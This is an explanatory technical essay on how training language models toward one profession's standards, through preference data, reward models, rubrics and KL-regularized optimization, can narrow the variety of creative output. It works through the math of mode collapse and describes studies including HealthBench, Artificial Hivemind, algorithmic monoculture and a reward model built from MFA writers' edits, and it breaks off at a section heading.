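# Training AI on One Profession's Standards and the Loss of Creative and Cultural Variety

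## Training a model toward one profession's standards

Companies build AI assistants by training a language model to predict text and then training it further to give answers that people rate highly. For some tasks, developers take their standard for a good answer from a profession, so physicians judge medical answers, lawyers judge legal work, and experienced writers judge fiction. Every profession has a canon, which here means the works, rules of craft and habits of judgment that it teaches and rewards. Training a model on a profession's judgments teaches it some of that canon.

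Suppose developers train an assistant by scoring its drafts according to the taste of one school of writers, such as graduates of American creative writing programs, and a thousand people then ask it for a short story. Each person may well get a better story than a less polished model would have written, but the stories may also resemble one another. Any similarity could come from the school's taste, from how strongly the developers trained the model toward it, or simply from a thousand people using the same model.

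### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares the responses of a base model and an assistant to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes on to write about the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, answers in two sentences and stops.

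Developers train a model toward one profession's standards during post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Preference learning follows. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a large number of these choices make up the preference data. The chosen answer may still not be good. Lambert describes preference learning as largely about style, which is also a large part of what a school of writers passes on.

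No company can put a human rater behind every training step, so engineers fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the preference data to give any answer a score. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 percent. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same result, because the chance depends only on the gap. A gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

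The formula discards information about how raters disagree. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer a story with a restrained ending and 27 prefer a melodramatic one. The reward model learns to score the restrained ending one point higher. It would learn the same scores whether the raters were two camps with firm and opposite tastes or a hundred people who all leaned mildly toward restraint. Lambert writes that modeling preferences "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function".

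In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, engineers add a KL penalty, which grows as the assistant departs from the starting model. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength, and a small β lets training change the assistant more. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results so they sum to one.

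Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference for both. As Lambert stresses, DPO still learns a reward implicitly, so switching to it does not remove the influence of the raters' taste.

A program can often check the answer in mathematics and code. Writing has no such check, as Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) note in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, so somebody has to judge it.

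### How a profession's norms enter the reward

Experts can judge the outputs directly. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on real work tasks, people from each occupation ranked pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Experts can also correct a draft, which produces a preference pair without a separate ranking, since the edited version is presumably better than the original. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a reward model on such edits by professional writers.

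Experts can also write down what they want in a rubric, a checklist for grading answers to a given request. Lambert reprints one for a museum curator who wants five mysterious artifacts for an exhibition, in which "exactly five" is a hard rule and engaging language is a softer principle. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training directly on rubric scores, with 7 to 20 items per request and labels running from "Essential" to "Pitfall". Rubrics from human annotators were scarce in medicine and science, so language models wrote these from reference answers. A rubric used in training can therefore be a model's paraphrase of a profession's standard.

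The last possibility is a model judge that imitates the experts. Its main attraction is its low cost. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one from an AI model under a cent. The *GDPval* team trained a grader that agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. *Xpertbench* (2026) gives its judge a rubric of 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task and some expert assessments as examples. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preferences have low noise and high bias. The bias is probably worse for variety, because random errors by many raters tend to cancel out, whereas a judge's consistent preference pushes every answer the same way.

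The choice of method also affects how much of the expertise is preserved. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing attorneys to assess AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, with outputs designed to have three levels of quality. The attorneys' judgments matched the intended order much more closely when they compared outputs in pairs (mean rank correlation 0.908) than when they scored them against rubrics (0.150). Legal work differs from literature, but the gap suggests that a rubric may capture the part of a canon that is easy to put into words and miss much of the rest.

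### HealthBench, where agreement is the aim

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers, applies the rubric method on a large scale. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. HealthBench is for evaluation, but *ConRub-Med* (2026) describes using rubrics to train medical models, through reinforcement learning on a checklist of equally weighted criteria.

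Physicians do not always agree on how to apply such criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 judgments on 34 of the criteria and found that physicians split in 22.5 percent of cases. Most cases had only two graders, so larger panels would have split more often. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation, while 82 percent was specific to the case. Splits were concentrated among borderline answers. OpenAI's grading model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

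A common standard is mostly desirable in medicine, where a thousand people with the same alarming chest pain should get the same advice. At least three physicians adjudicated every example in HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench, according to OpenMFM's slide review *HealthBench Professional* (2026). Few readers would want short stories held to a common standard in this way.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to sort tasks into eight kinds. A question with one correct answer needs no variety. A mathematics problem can have several methods but one result. A request for creative writing leaves room for different plots, genres and settings, so sameness loses something there that it does not lose in arithmetic.

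### Four levels at which variety can fall

Homogenization means growing likeness, and it matters a great deal what is growing like what.

The narrowest case of lost variety is mode collapse, in which one model's answers to one prompt cluster around a few outputs although many others would be as good.

Answers can also converge across models, so switching to a competitor adds little variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests, then took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted the models that wrote them. The count would be one if each model's answers were unlike any other model's. It averaged about eight. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) add, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, that the count would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an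 answer. An average of eight shows real overlap, but nobody has measured the count for 25 independent human writers.

The variety of a model's output can differ from the variety of the work people produce with it. Writers edit, discard and ignore what a model offers, so a repetitive model need not make their work repetitive. A model that offers each writer five very different plots could still make writers' work more alike if everyone gets the same five.

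Finally, differences between cultures can shrink. Stories from Lagos and Oslo might become more like each other, or more like American stories, while the range of stories within each city stays the same or widens. Measuring variety within one country would not reveal this.

### Measuring variety

The oldest measures of textual diversity count words. One such measure divides the number of distinct words or short phrases in a set of texts by the total number. It is easy to compute and understand, but *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that such counts capture only surface variation. For example, "Time is a river" and "the hours flow like a stream" share almost no words but express the same idea.

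Sentence embeddings partly solve this problem. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Researchers usually compare two texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. It is harder to decide what counts as high similarity. *Artificial Hivemind* treated 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared its results with answers to unrelated prompts, whose similarity Schaeffer and colleagues put at about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of same-prompt pairs did, so some convergence remains,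 though much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts implied.

Averages can also obscure differences in variety. Su and colleagues separate three properties of a varied collection: how many kinds of item it holds, how evenly the items are spread across those kinds, and how far apart the kinds are. They tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 items in which only one property changed at a time. Average distance between pairs, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three properties.

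The Vendi score measures variety more intuitively, as the effective number of different items in a collection. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecologists, who count the "effective number" of species in a habitat. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where K is a table of the similarities between all n items and the λ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which act as shares and sum to one. Ten wholly different stories score 10, and ten copies of one story score 1. Five copies each of two unrelated stories score 2, while nine copies of one and a single copy of the other score 1.38.

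*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) explains that the standard score weights items by how common they are, so rare ones hardly affect it. In the same two-story setup, shrinking a minority tradition from 5 percent of the collection to 1 percent lowers the score only from 1.22 to 1.06. The score also depends entirely on the similarity function the researcher picks, and it ignores quality, so a collection of unrelated gibberish would score very high.

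Schaeffer and colleagues ran into another problem when they applied an effective number to metaphors. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers, yet the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. Much of that came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86.

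Jain and colleagues tested how well these measures match what readers notice by asking annotators whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs differed in a meaningful way. Across all tasks, word counts correlated with the majority view at 0.63 and embeddings at 0.78 (the paper's introduction gives slightly higher figures). Model judges given the kind of difference that mattered for the task reached 0.90 to 0.94. On creative writing, this advantage mostly disappeared, with the judges at 0.67 to 0.87 and embeddings at 0.79, and the annotators also agreed less with one another. The samples are small, but variety looks hardest to measure in fiction.

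These numbers also need to be compared with human answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does it constantly might be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but dropped them because they suspected most came from language models.

### Three possible causes

The content of the reward is the most obvious possible cause of a loss of variety. If raters from one school consistently prefer restraint to melodrama, restrained work will score higher. Raters from several traditions might produce a different target, but a single score would still combine their tastes into one ranking.

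How common a preferred style becomes also depends on how strongly the model is optimized. In the example above, a one-point gap reflected a preference held by 73 raters in 100. Light training on that gap makes restrained endings somewhat more common, but hard training can make them nearly universal even though the raters are as divided as before.

The more people use a model, the further any narrowing spreads. A workshop teacher with strong opinions reaches perhaps a dozen students a term, while over 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT health questions by early 2026, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. When a model's range is narrower than that of its users, each new user who relies on it adds to the loss of variety. If one model's stories differed as much as those of a thousand separate writers, a thousand people could use it without any such loss.

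Post-training introduces a target and pushes the model toward it at the same time, so comparing a base model with the finished assistant cannot separate the effect of what the reward favors from the effect of how strongly the model was optimized. An experiment has to hold one of these fixed while varying the other. Researchers can train on the same raters' choices at several values of β, or change the raters while keeping β and the amount of training the same.

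## Why maximizing a reward narrows the range of answers

The trade-off between reward and KL penalty has an exact solution, so developers can calculate the effect of β, the weight on the penalty, before training a model. At commonly used values of β, a slight preference among raters is enough to make the model almost always produce the kind of answer they prefer.

### The optimum and the odds between two answers

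Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and R(y) for the reward that the answer earns. The starting model is usually a model after SFT, but the base model can stand in for it here. Training searches for new probabilities π(y) that maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers the trained model gives. It is zero if training has changed nothing. If every answer the model now gives is ten times as likely as before, it equals log 10, or about 2.3. The maximum lies at

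π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Solving this equation for R(y) and putting the result into the objective turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term is the same for every model, and a KL term is never negative, so the best a model can do is bring the second term to zero by matching π* exactly.

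Dividing the solution for answer A by the solution for answer B removes Z and leaves the odds between them:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp((R(A) − R(B)) / β)

Suppose the base model tells 60 percent of its stories in a restrained style and 40 percent in a melodramatic one, and every restrained story earns 0.2 more reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means raters would pick the restrained story only 55 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, the exponential factor is exp(2), or about 7.4, so the odds of a restrained story rise from 1.5 to about 11, and restrained stories make up 92 percent of the output. At β = 0.02, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the share is 99.997 percent. If a thousand people each asked for one story, about 400 would get melodrama from the base model, 83 at β = 0.1, and most likely none at β = 0.02.

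Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. A value of β from one project therefore means little in another unless both projects score answers on the same scale.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the optimal model produces essentially one kind of output, "even with unlimited compute, high quality data, and perfect optimization". In their example, two answers start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the higher-reward answer ends up more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. On this account, a better training algorithm would make mode collapse worse by coming closer to the optimum, whereas researchers had often treated the collapse as a defect of the algorithm.

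*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this by proving that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. Both results are correct, but they use different definitions of collapse. A one-in-33,000 chance of a melodramatic story is above zero, but a person who asks for ten stories will almost certainly not get one. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as varied only if all the high-reward answers have a high probability, which is closer to what a reader would mean.

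### Equal rewards keep the old bias

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is exp(0), or 1, so the odds between them stay the same as in the starting model at every β. This is the second point in GX-Chen and colleagues. It matters most where a program checks the answer and gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong, because a rare but correct method stays as rare, relative to a common correct one, as it was before training.

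The same would apply to fiction scored against a rubric. Suppose the rubric has items for consistent point of view and convincing dialogue but none for setting, and the base model sets sixty stories in an American suburb for every one in Lagos. If the stories are otherwise equally good, the optimum keeps the ratio at sixty to one, so leaving setting out of the rubric doesn't remove the base model's bias.

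In practice, training may not preserve the ratio even when the rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned nothing. The optimum would have kept the starting model's mixture of the two. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred.

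Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation in terms of how training moves rather than where it should end. They consider training on reward alone and derive the rate at which the odds between two answers change:

rate of change of log(p(A)/p(B)) = p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose two equally good openings have probabilities of 30 and 20 percent, and the other 50 percent of the model's answers are failures. If good openings earn a reward of 1 and failures earn 0, the average is 0.5, so both openings have an advantage of 0.5. The more common opening gets a push of 0.15 and the other gets a push of 0.10. This widens the gap between their probabilities, so the next pushes are even more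 unequal.

With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps the original ratio, so a long enough run with exact updates should drift back toward it. Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call the collapse unavoidable with or without the penalty, because their equation has no penalty term. The push toward collapse also weakens as failures disappear, because the average reward approaches the reward for a good answer. But when β is small, the penalty only weakly pulls the model back, and a model that has stopped producing one of the openings no longer generates the samples that would restore it. In their test on a grid with four equally rewarded peaks, GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, put most of its probability on one peak despite a bonus for exploring.

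### A majority becomes near unanimity

The toy example started from a reward gap. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, start from the raters themselves. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, a reward model that fits the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a lead of log(p/(1 − p)). Putting that lead into the odds gives

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

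Maximizing the reward raises the odds implied by the raters' split to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put the usual β for RLHF and DPO between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power lies between 10 and 100. If two answers start out equally likely and β = 0.1, a 60/40 split among raters gives odds of 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The model then produces the majority's choice about 98 percent of the time. With an 80/20 split, it does so 99.9999 percent of the time. In the earlier example, where 73 raters in 100 preferred a restrained ending, the odds would be more than 20,000 to 1.

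At β = 1 the power is 1, and answers that began equally likely would appear in proportion to the raters' preferences. The gap between the reward model's scores therefore still reflects the size of the minority, but training with a smaller β magnifies that gap, so the minority's preferred answers appear less often than its size would predict.

Whether magnifying the majority preference is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and much of that was probably random error. When disagreement is random error, magnifying the majority cancels individual mistakes, as a vote does. They found that quality fell when they set their own training method to fully proportional output, and that an intermediate setting worked best.

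However, the 40 writers in 100 who prefer melodrama are not wrong, and there may be good reasons to want some of what they like. Even in mathematics, the less preferred approach can be useful. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem on which 60 percent of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40 percent use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a model that nearly always tries constructions will fail however many attempts it gets.

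### Raters who prefer the familiar

Raters may also share a preference that has little to do with the work's merit. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias, the tendency to prefer familiar text when quality is equal. They base the idea on psychological findings that people come to like things they have met before and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

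To put this into the mathematics, Zhang and colleagues split the reward into two parts, leaving aside random noise:

R(y) = U(y) + α × log π₀(y)

U(y) is the answer's real quality. The logarithm of its probability under the base model stands in for familiarity, since a base model gives high probability to text that resembles what it has read. The coefficient α measures how much raters care about familiarity. Inserting this reward into the optimum gives π₀(y) × exp(U(y)/β) × exp((α/β) × log π₀(y)), and the last factor is simply π₀(y) raised to the power α/β. So

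π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(U(y)/β)

When two answers are equally good, the second factor cancels and only the power affects their ratio. If α equaled β, the power would be 2, and a 60/40 mixture of equally good styles would become 69/31. If α were ten times β, the power would be 11 and the mixture would be about 99 to 1. Equally good styles no longer keep their starting ratio, because the preference for familiarity favors whichever was already more common. A model can therefore become more conventional than its base model even if no rater thought the conventional answers were better written.

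The evidence that α is above zero comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a test on 6,874 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. In these pairs, the response with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5 Base, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

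Those estimates can't be used in the example above because they come from the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The helpfulness ratings also have their own scale. So the test supports the sign of α but doesn't establish the size of the exponent. Responses matched on correctness can also differ in other kinds of quality. A clearly organized response may be both more helpful and more predictable, in which case some of the estimated α reflects a reasonable preference for good organization.

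HelpSteer also provides no direct evidence about professional writers, who may dislike the phrases that other people find comfortable. For such raters, α could be negative. If α were −β/2, the power would be one half, and a 60/40 mixture of equally good styles would shift to about 55/45. But a profession has its own clichés, and writers who mark down one from advertising may not notice one from a fiction workshop. The base model's probabilities would not reflect that kind of typicality, because workshop fiction is only a small part of its training data.

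### What a professional canon changes

A canon affects the formula through R, which determines which answers become more likely, while β determines by how much. Suppose a second school of raters prefers melodrama to restraint by 0.2, the same margin by which the first school preferred restraint, and developers train one model on each school's judgments. The table gives the share of each model's stories that are in its own school's preferred style.

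| β | Restraint preferred (60% at the start) | Melodrama preferred (40% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 83% |
| 0.02 | 99.997% | 99.993% |

At β = 0.02, the two models' stories are almost equally monotonous but have nothing in common. Measuring only the variety of each model's stories would not show which school had trained it. A model's repetitiveness is also no evidence that its raters had narrow taste, because any single reward that ranks one answer above another will make a model repetitive if training optimizes for it strongly enough.

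The second column also shows an exception when the reward is applied lightly, because favoring a style that the base model neglected makes the output more varied at first. The split is even when β is about 0.49, and it does not become more lopsided than the original until β falls below about 0.25. GX-Chen and colleagues similarly describe β as the setting that determines whether the model favors a well-rewarded answer that used to be rare or a less rewarded one that used to be common. A canon from outside the mainstream could widen a model's range if developers applied it lightly.

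How firmly a profession agrees also matters. If 99 writers in 100 prefer restraint, the Bradley-Terry gap is 4.6, twenty-three times the gap in the example, so the same β narrows the output far more. The content of a canon and the strength of optimization are therefore separate causes whose effects multiply.

The two-style example gives every story in a style the same score, but scores can also vary within a style. Suppose all restrained stories score 0.5, while nine melodramas in ten score 0.2 and the tenth scores 0.7. The base model again starts with 60 percent restrained stories and 40 percent melodramas. Restrained stories average 0.5 and melodramas 0.25, and at β = 0.1 restrained stories make up 66 percent of the output. At β = 0.02, melodramas make up 99.9 percent, nearly all of them from the top tenth. Hard optimization favors the style that contains the highest-scoring answers, even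 if the raters thought most of that style was poor. The few pieces a school's reward model scores highest can therefore be a better guide to what a heavily optimized model will write than the school's typical judgment.

### Where real training departs from the formula

Developers don't train language models all the way to the optimum. They end runs after a fixed number of steps, and often stop earlier if quality starts to slip, so the narrowing can be much milder than the formula suggests. In a second experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests using a reward model, then tested it on creative questions. With ordinary GRPO, the average training reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8. An embedding measure of variety fell from 0.220 to 0.193, the number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed (from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the error), and variety of phrasing increased.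 The experiment covers only one small model, but the narrowing was far milder than one answer becoming 10^43 times as likely as another.

In the number task, training lost variety that the formula would have kept between two equally rewarded numbers. In the chat task, the model kept more variety than the optimum would have, and by most measures it kept most of its variety on open-ended requests. The formula is therefore best read as showing which way training pushes a model, and how far the model moves has to be measured after training.

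The formula also doesn't account for errors in the reward. Random mistakes by raters shrink the gap between two answers, which slows the narrowing but rarely stops it. Suppose raters prefer restraint 80 percent of the time, and then half of all judgments are replaced by coin flips. The recorded preference for restraint falls to 65 percent. If the model starts out evenly split between the two answers and β = 0.1, it still ends up choosing restraint 99.8 percent of the time.

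If raters have no preference between two styles, their rewards should be equal, and the optimum keeps the starting ratio. But a reward model is fitted to a limited sample and will probably give one style a slightly higher score by accident. At β = 0.01, an accidental lead of 0.05 becomes odds of about 148 to 1. The output would then suggest a strong preference that no rater held. Developers could check for this by refitting the reward model to a fresh sample of the same raters' choices. If the other style now scores higher, the original lead did not come from the profession's standards.

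Researchers also disagree about whether the form of the penalty is partly responsible. The usual KL term averages over the trained model's answers, so it penalizes the model heavily for giving an answer the target excludes but only lightly for leaving out one it includes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes right-or-wrong rewards and attributes mode collapse to this asymmetry when the model cannot reproduce its target exactly. The model then concentrates on a few outputs that are safely correct. An objective that averaged over the target's answers could in principle avoid this, because it would penalize omissions more heavily.

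GX-Chen and colleagues accept that reasoning for models too rigid to match their target. They argue that it applies poorly to flexible models such as large language models, and that reversing the KL penalty alone does not guarantee variety. They find that either form of penalty can produce varied or narrow output, depending on β, the rewards and the starting probabilities. The number task partly supports them, because reversing the penalty alone did not solve the problem there. But that task has only two right answers, and it is harder to say whether a language model is flexible enough to match a target spread over millions of possible stories.

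### Many people, one evaluator

None of this arithmetic depends on how many people use the model, but the more who do, the further its narrowing spreads.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a model can leave everyone worse off even if the model has better judgment than the people who rely on it. The paper considers two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. The candidates have a true order of merit that neither firm can see. Each firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those of the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is left.

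If the algorithm wrongly ranks a weak candidate second, whichever firm hires second will hire that candidate. An independent evaluator, though less accurate overall, might well have caught the error. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than human evaluators and that each firm will prefer whatever its rival does, even though both firms would do better on average if both used humans. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must still be better on average than the second choice on that list. Second, a firm must do better when the rival that hires before it is less accurate.

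The harm in their examples is small. In one case with three candidates, the firms lose about 4 percent. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 when they share the algorithm and 0.552 when they use separate human evaluators. The harm also depends on how evaluators make errors. It disappears under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to whole rankings. Under this model, the second candidate on a shared list is as good on average as the first remaining candidate on a new, independent list, so firms should always use the most accurate ranking available. If the algorithm is accurate enough, sharing it is better for everybody.

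*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later put a limit on the damage. It proves that when firms choose their own sources of advice, they get at least half the best possible total value. This holds for any number of firms and sources, as long as no candidate has negative value and each source is more likely to order two candidates correctly than wrongly. Without the last condition, no minimum share is guaranteed. The paper calls the result reassuring, but it is only mildly so, because half the value can still be lost in the worst case.

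Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend sharing more strongly. They point out that human evaluators make many of the same mistakes, so separate judgments are less independent than the model assumes. A shared evaluator could also combine all the information separate evaluators have. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared evaluator that averaged the separate scores hired the best people, separate evaluators did nearly as well, and an ordinary shared evaluator did somewhat worse. They doubt that combining information this way is always practical. They also take seriously an objection few others had raised, that a shared evaluator keeps choosing familiar options and never learns that it has underrated something new.

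Their pooled evaluator would work well if publishers all wanted the same thing from a manuscript and differed only in their errors. It would help less when traditions disagree about what makes a manuscript good, because the pooled score is still a single ranking. The hiring models have the same limitation, since they assume a true order of merit and count only the total quality of the people hired. If they were applied to manuscripts, a second restrained masterpiece would add as much as the first. Kleinberg and Raghavan do mention missed hit songs as a possible cost of monoculture, but they mean good songs that nobody picked, rather than a lack of variety among the good songs.

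Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models that second kind of loss. In his model, people use AI tools to produce work, and each piece is worth less when more people produce the same thing. The word game Scattergories works this way, since an answer such as "salmon" for a fish beginning with S scores only if no other player wrote it. Raghavan proves that stronger competition pushes users toward more varied output, though still less varied than would be best for the group. When he had language models play the game, which language model did best depended on the level of competition, and those that did worse alone still won some of the market.

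This counteracts the effect of scale, and it suggests that writers who sell their work have a reason to avoid the style the model produces most often. How far they can move away from it depends partly on β. Raghavan assumes that a user can make a tool's answers more or less varied by changing the prompt or the sampling settings, but cannot reverse the order in which the tool ranks them. A novelist who wants melodrama might get it this way from a model that writes it 8 percent of the time. If the model writes it once in 33,000 stories, switching to another model is probably easier, but that helps only if the other model's developers trained it on a different taste.

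## Reward models trained on professional writers' edits

At least one published reward model comes from a real school of raters, unlike the two imaginary schools in the last section. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu paid writers to correct AI prose, then trained a model to score writing the way those writers did. The writers held, or were studying for, a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the degree that American creative writing programs award.

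### What the writers corrected

The corrections make up a corpus called LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), which Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) describe in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* They began with 1,057 published paragraphs, 815 of them from fiction in The New Yorker and most of the rest from The New York Times. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a question, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each answered a third of the questions. The prompt told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to "focus on nuance, simplicity, and subtext", so it already described much of one school's idea of good prose.

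Eight writers first edited 200 of the answers and named each problem in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven faults, keeping only those that at least four of the eight writers had raised:

- cliché
- unnecessary exposition
- purple prose
- poor sentence structure
- lack of specific detail
- awkward word choice
- inconsistent tense

Eighteen writers, three of them from the first group, then edited all 1,057 answers. They were between 26 and 35 years old, came from the mailing lists of American MFA programs, and included magazine editors, teachers, poets and a screenwriter. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per answer. Awkward wording accounted for 28 percent of these, sentence structure for 20 percent, exposition for 18 percent and cliché for 17 percent.

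One of the rules behind the edits comes from writing teachers. A magazine editor in the group told the researchers that the AI paragraphs constantly used "seem to" before a verb. He called this inelegant rather than wrong, and said many writing teachers had told him to avoid it. One edit in the corpus changes "seemed to hover" to "hovered". Training a reward model on such edits can spread the teachers' advice to people who have never taken a writing class.

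The writers scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Some were much harsher than others (one writer's median score for the unedited text was 7, another's was 2), so the researchers put all the scores on a common scale. On that scale, AI fiction averaged 4.5 whichever model wrote it, and non-fiction averaged 5.0 to 5.2. Editing raised the score of one example, about waiting in a car during a storm, from 3.3 to 7.0. Among other changes, the writer cut a clause about rain "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart".

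Because the writers graded their own edits, higher scores alone are weak evidence of improvement. In a separate, more convincing test, twelve of the writers ranked different versions of paragraphs they had not seen before, without knowing who or what had edited them. They ranked the writer-edited version first 65 percent of the time. Writer-edited versions had an average rank of 1.5, against 1.99 for versions edited by language models and 2.51 for the unedited text.

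Agreement among the writers was modest. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.505, but three people ranking at random would average 0.33. Three writers also edited the same 50 paragraphs. The overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell to 0.23 when a match also required naming the same fault.

The three writers differed even more in their replacements. All three objected to a line about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", another had the numbers racing one another to a great height, and the third deleted the line. Chakrabarty and colleagues welcome such differences as a protection against homogenization. Hard optimization could still remove them if the reward model scored one version slightly higher.

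### From edits to a score

The reward model comes from a second paper by the same researchers, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, which gives the size of LAMP as 1,282 pairs, 225 more than the original 1,057. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Counting every version of the 50 paragraphs that three writers each edited would add only 100 pairs.

Chakrabarty and colleagues set aside 1,000 pairs for training and made four exercises from each. In two of them, the model sees the draft and the edited version side by side, once in each order, and has to pick the better one. In the other two, it has to score a single paragraph. The researchers trained ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that reads text but does not write it, on all 4,000 exercises. It scores a paragraph by condensing the text into a list of numbers and converting that list into a single number from 1 to 10. The researchers call the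 trained model the Writing Quality Reward Model.

They also trained Llama 3.1 70B, a far larger model, on the same exercises. It did worse, though adding explanations to its training examples helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these explanations by imitating five from professional writers, so the larger model learned part of the profession's reasoning from another model's paraphrase.

### What the 74 percent measures

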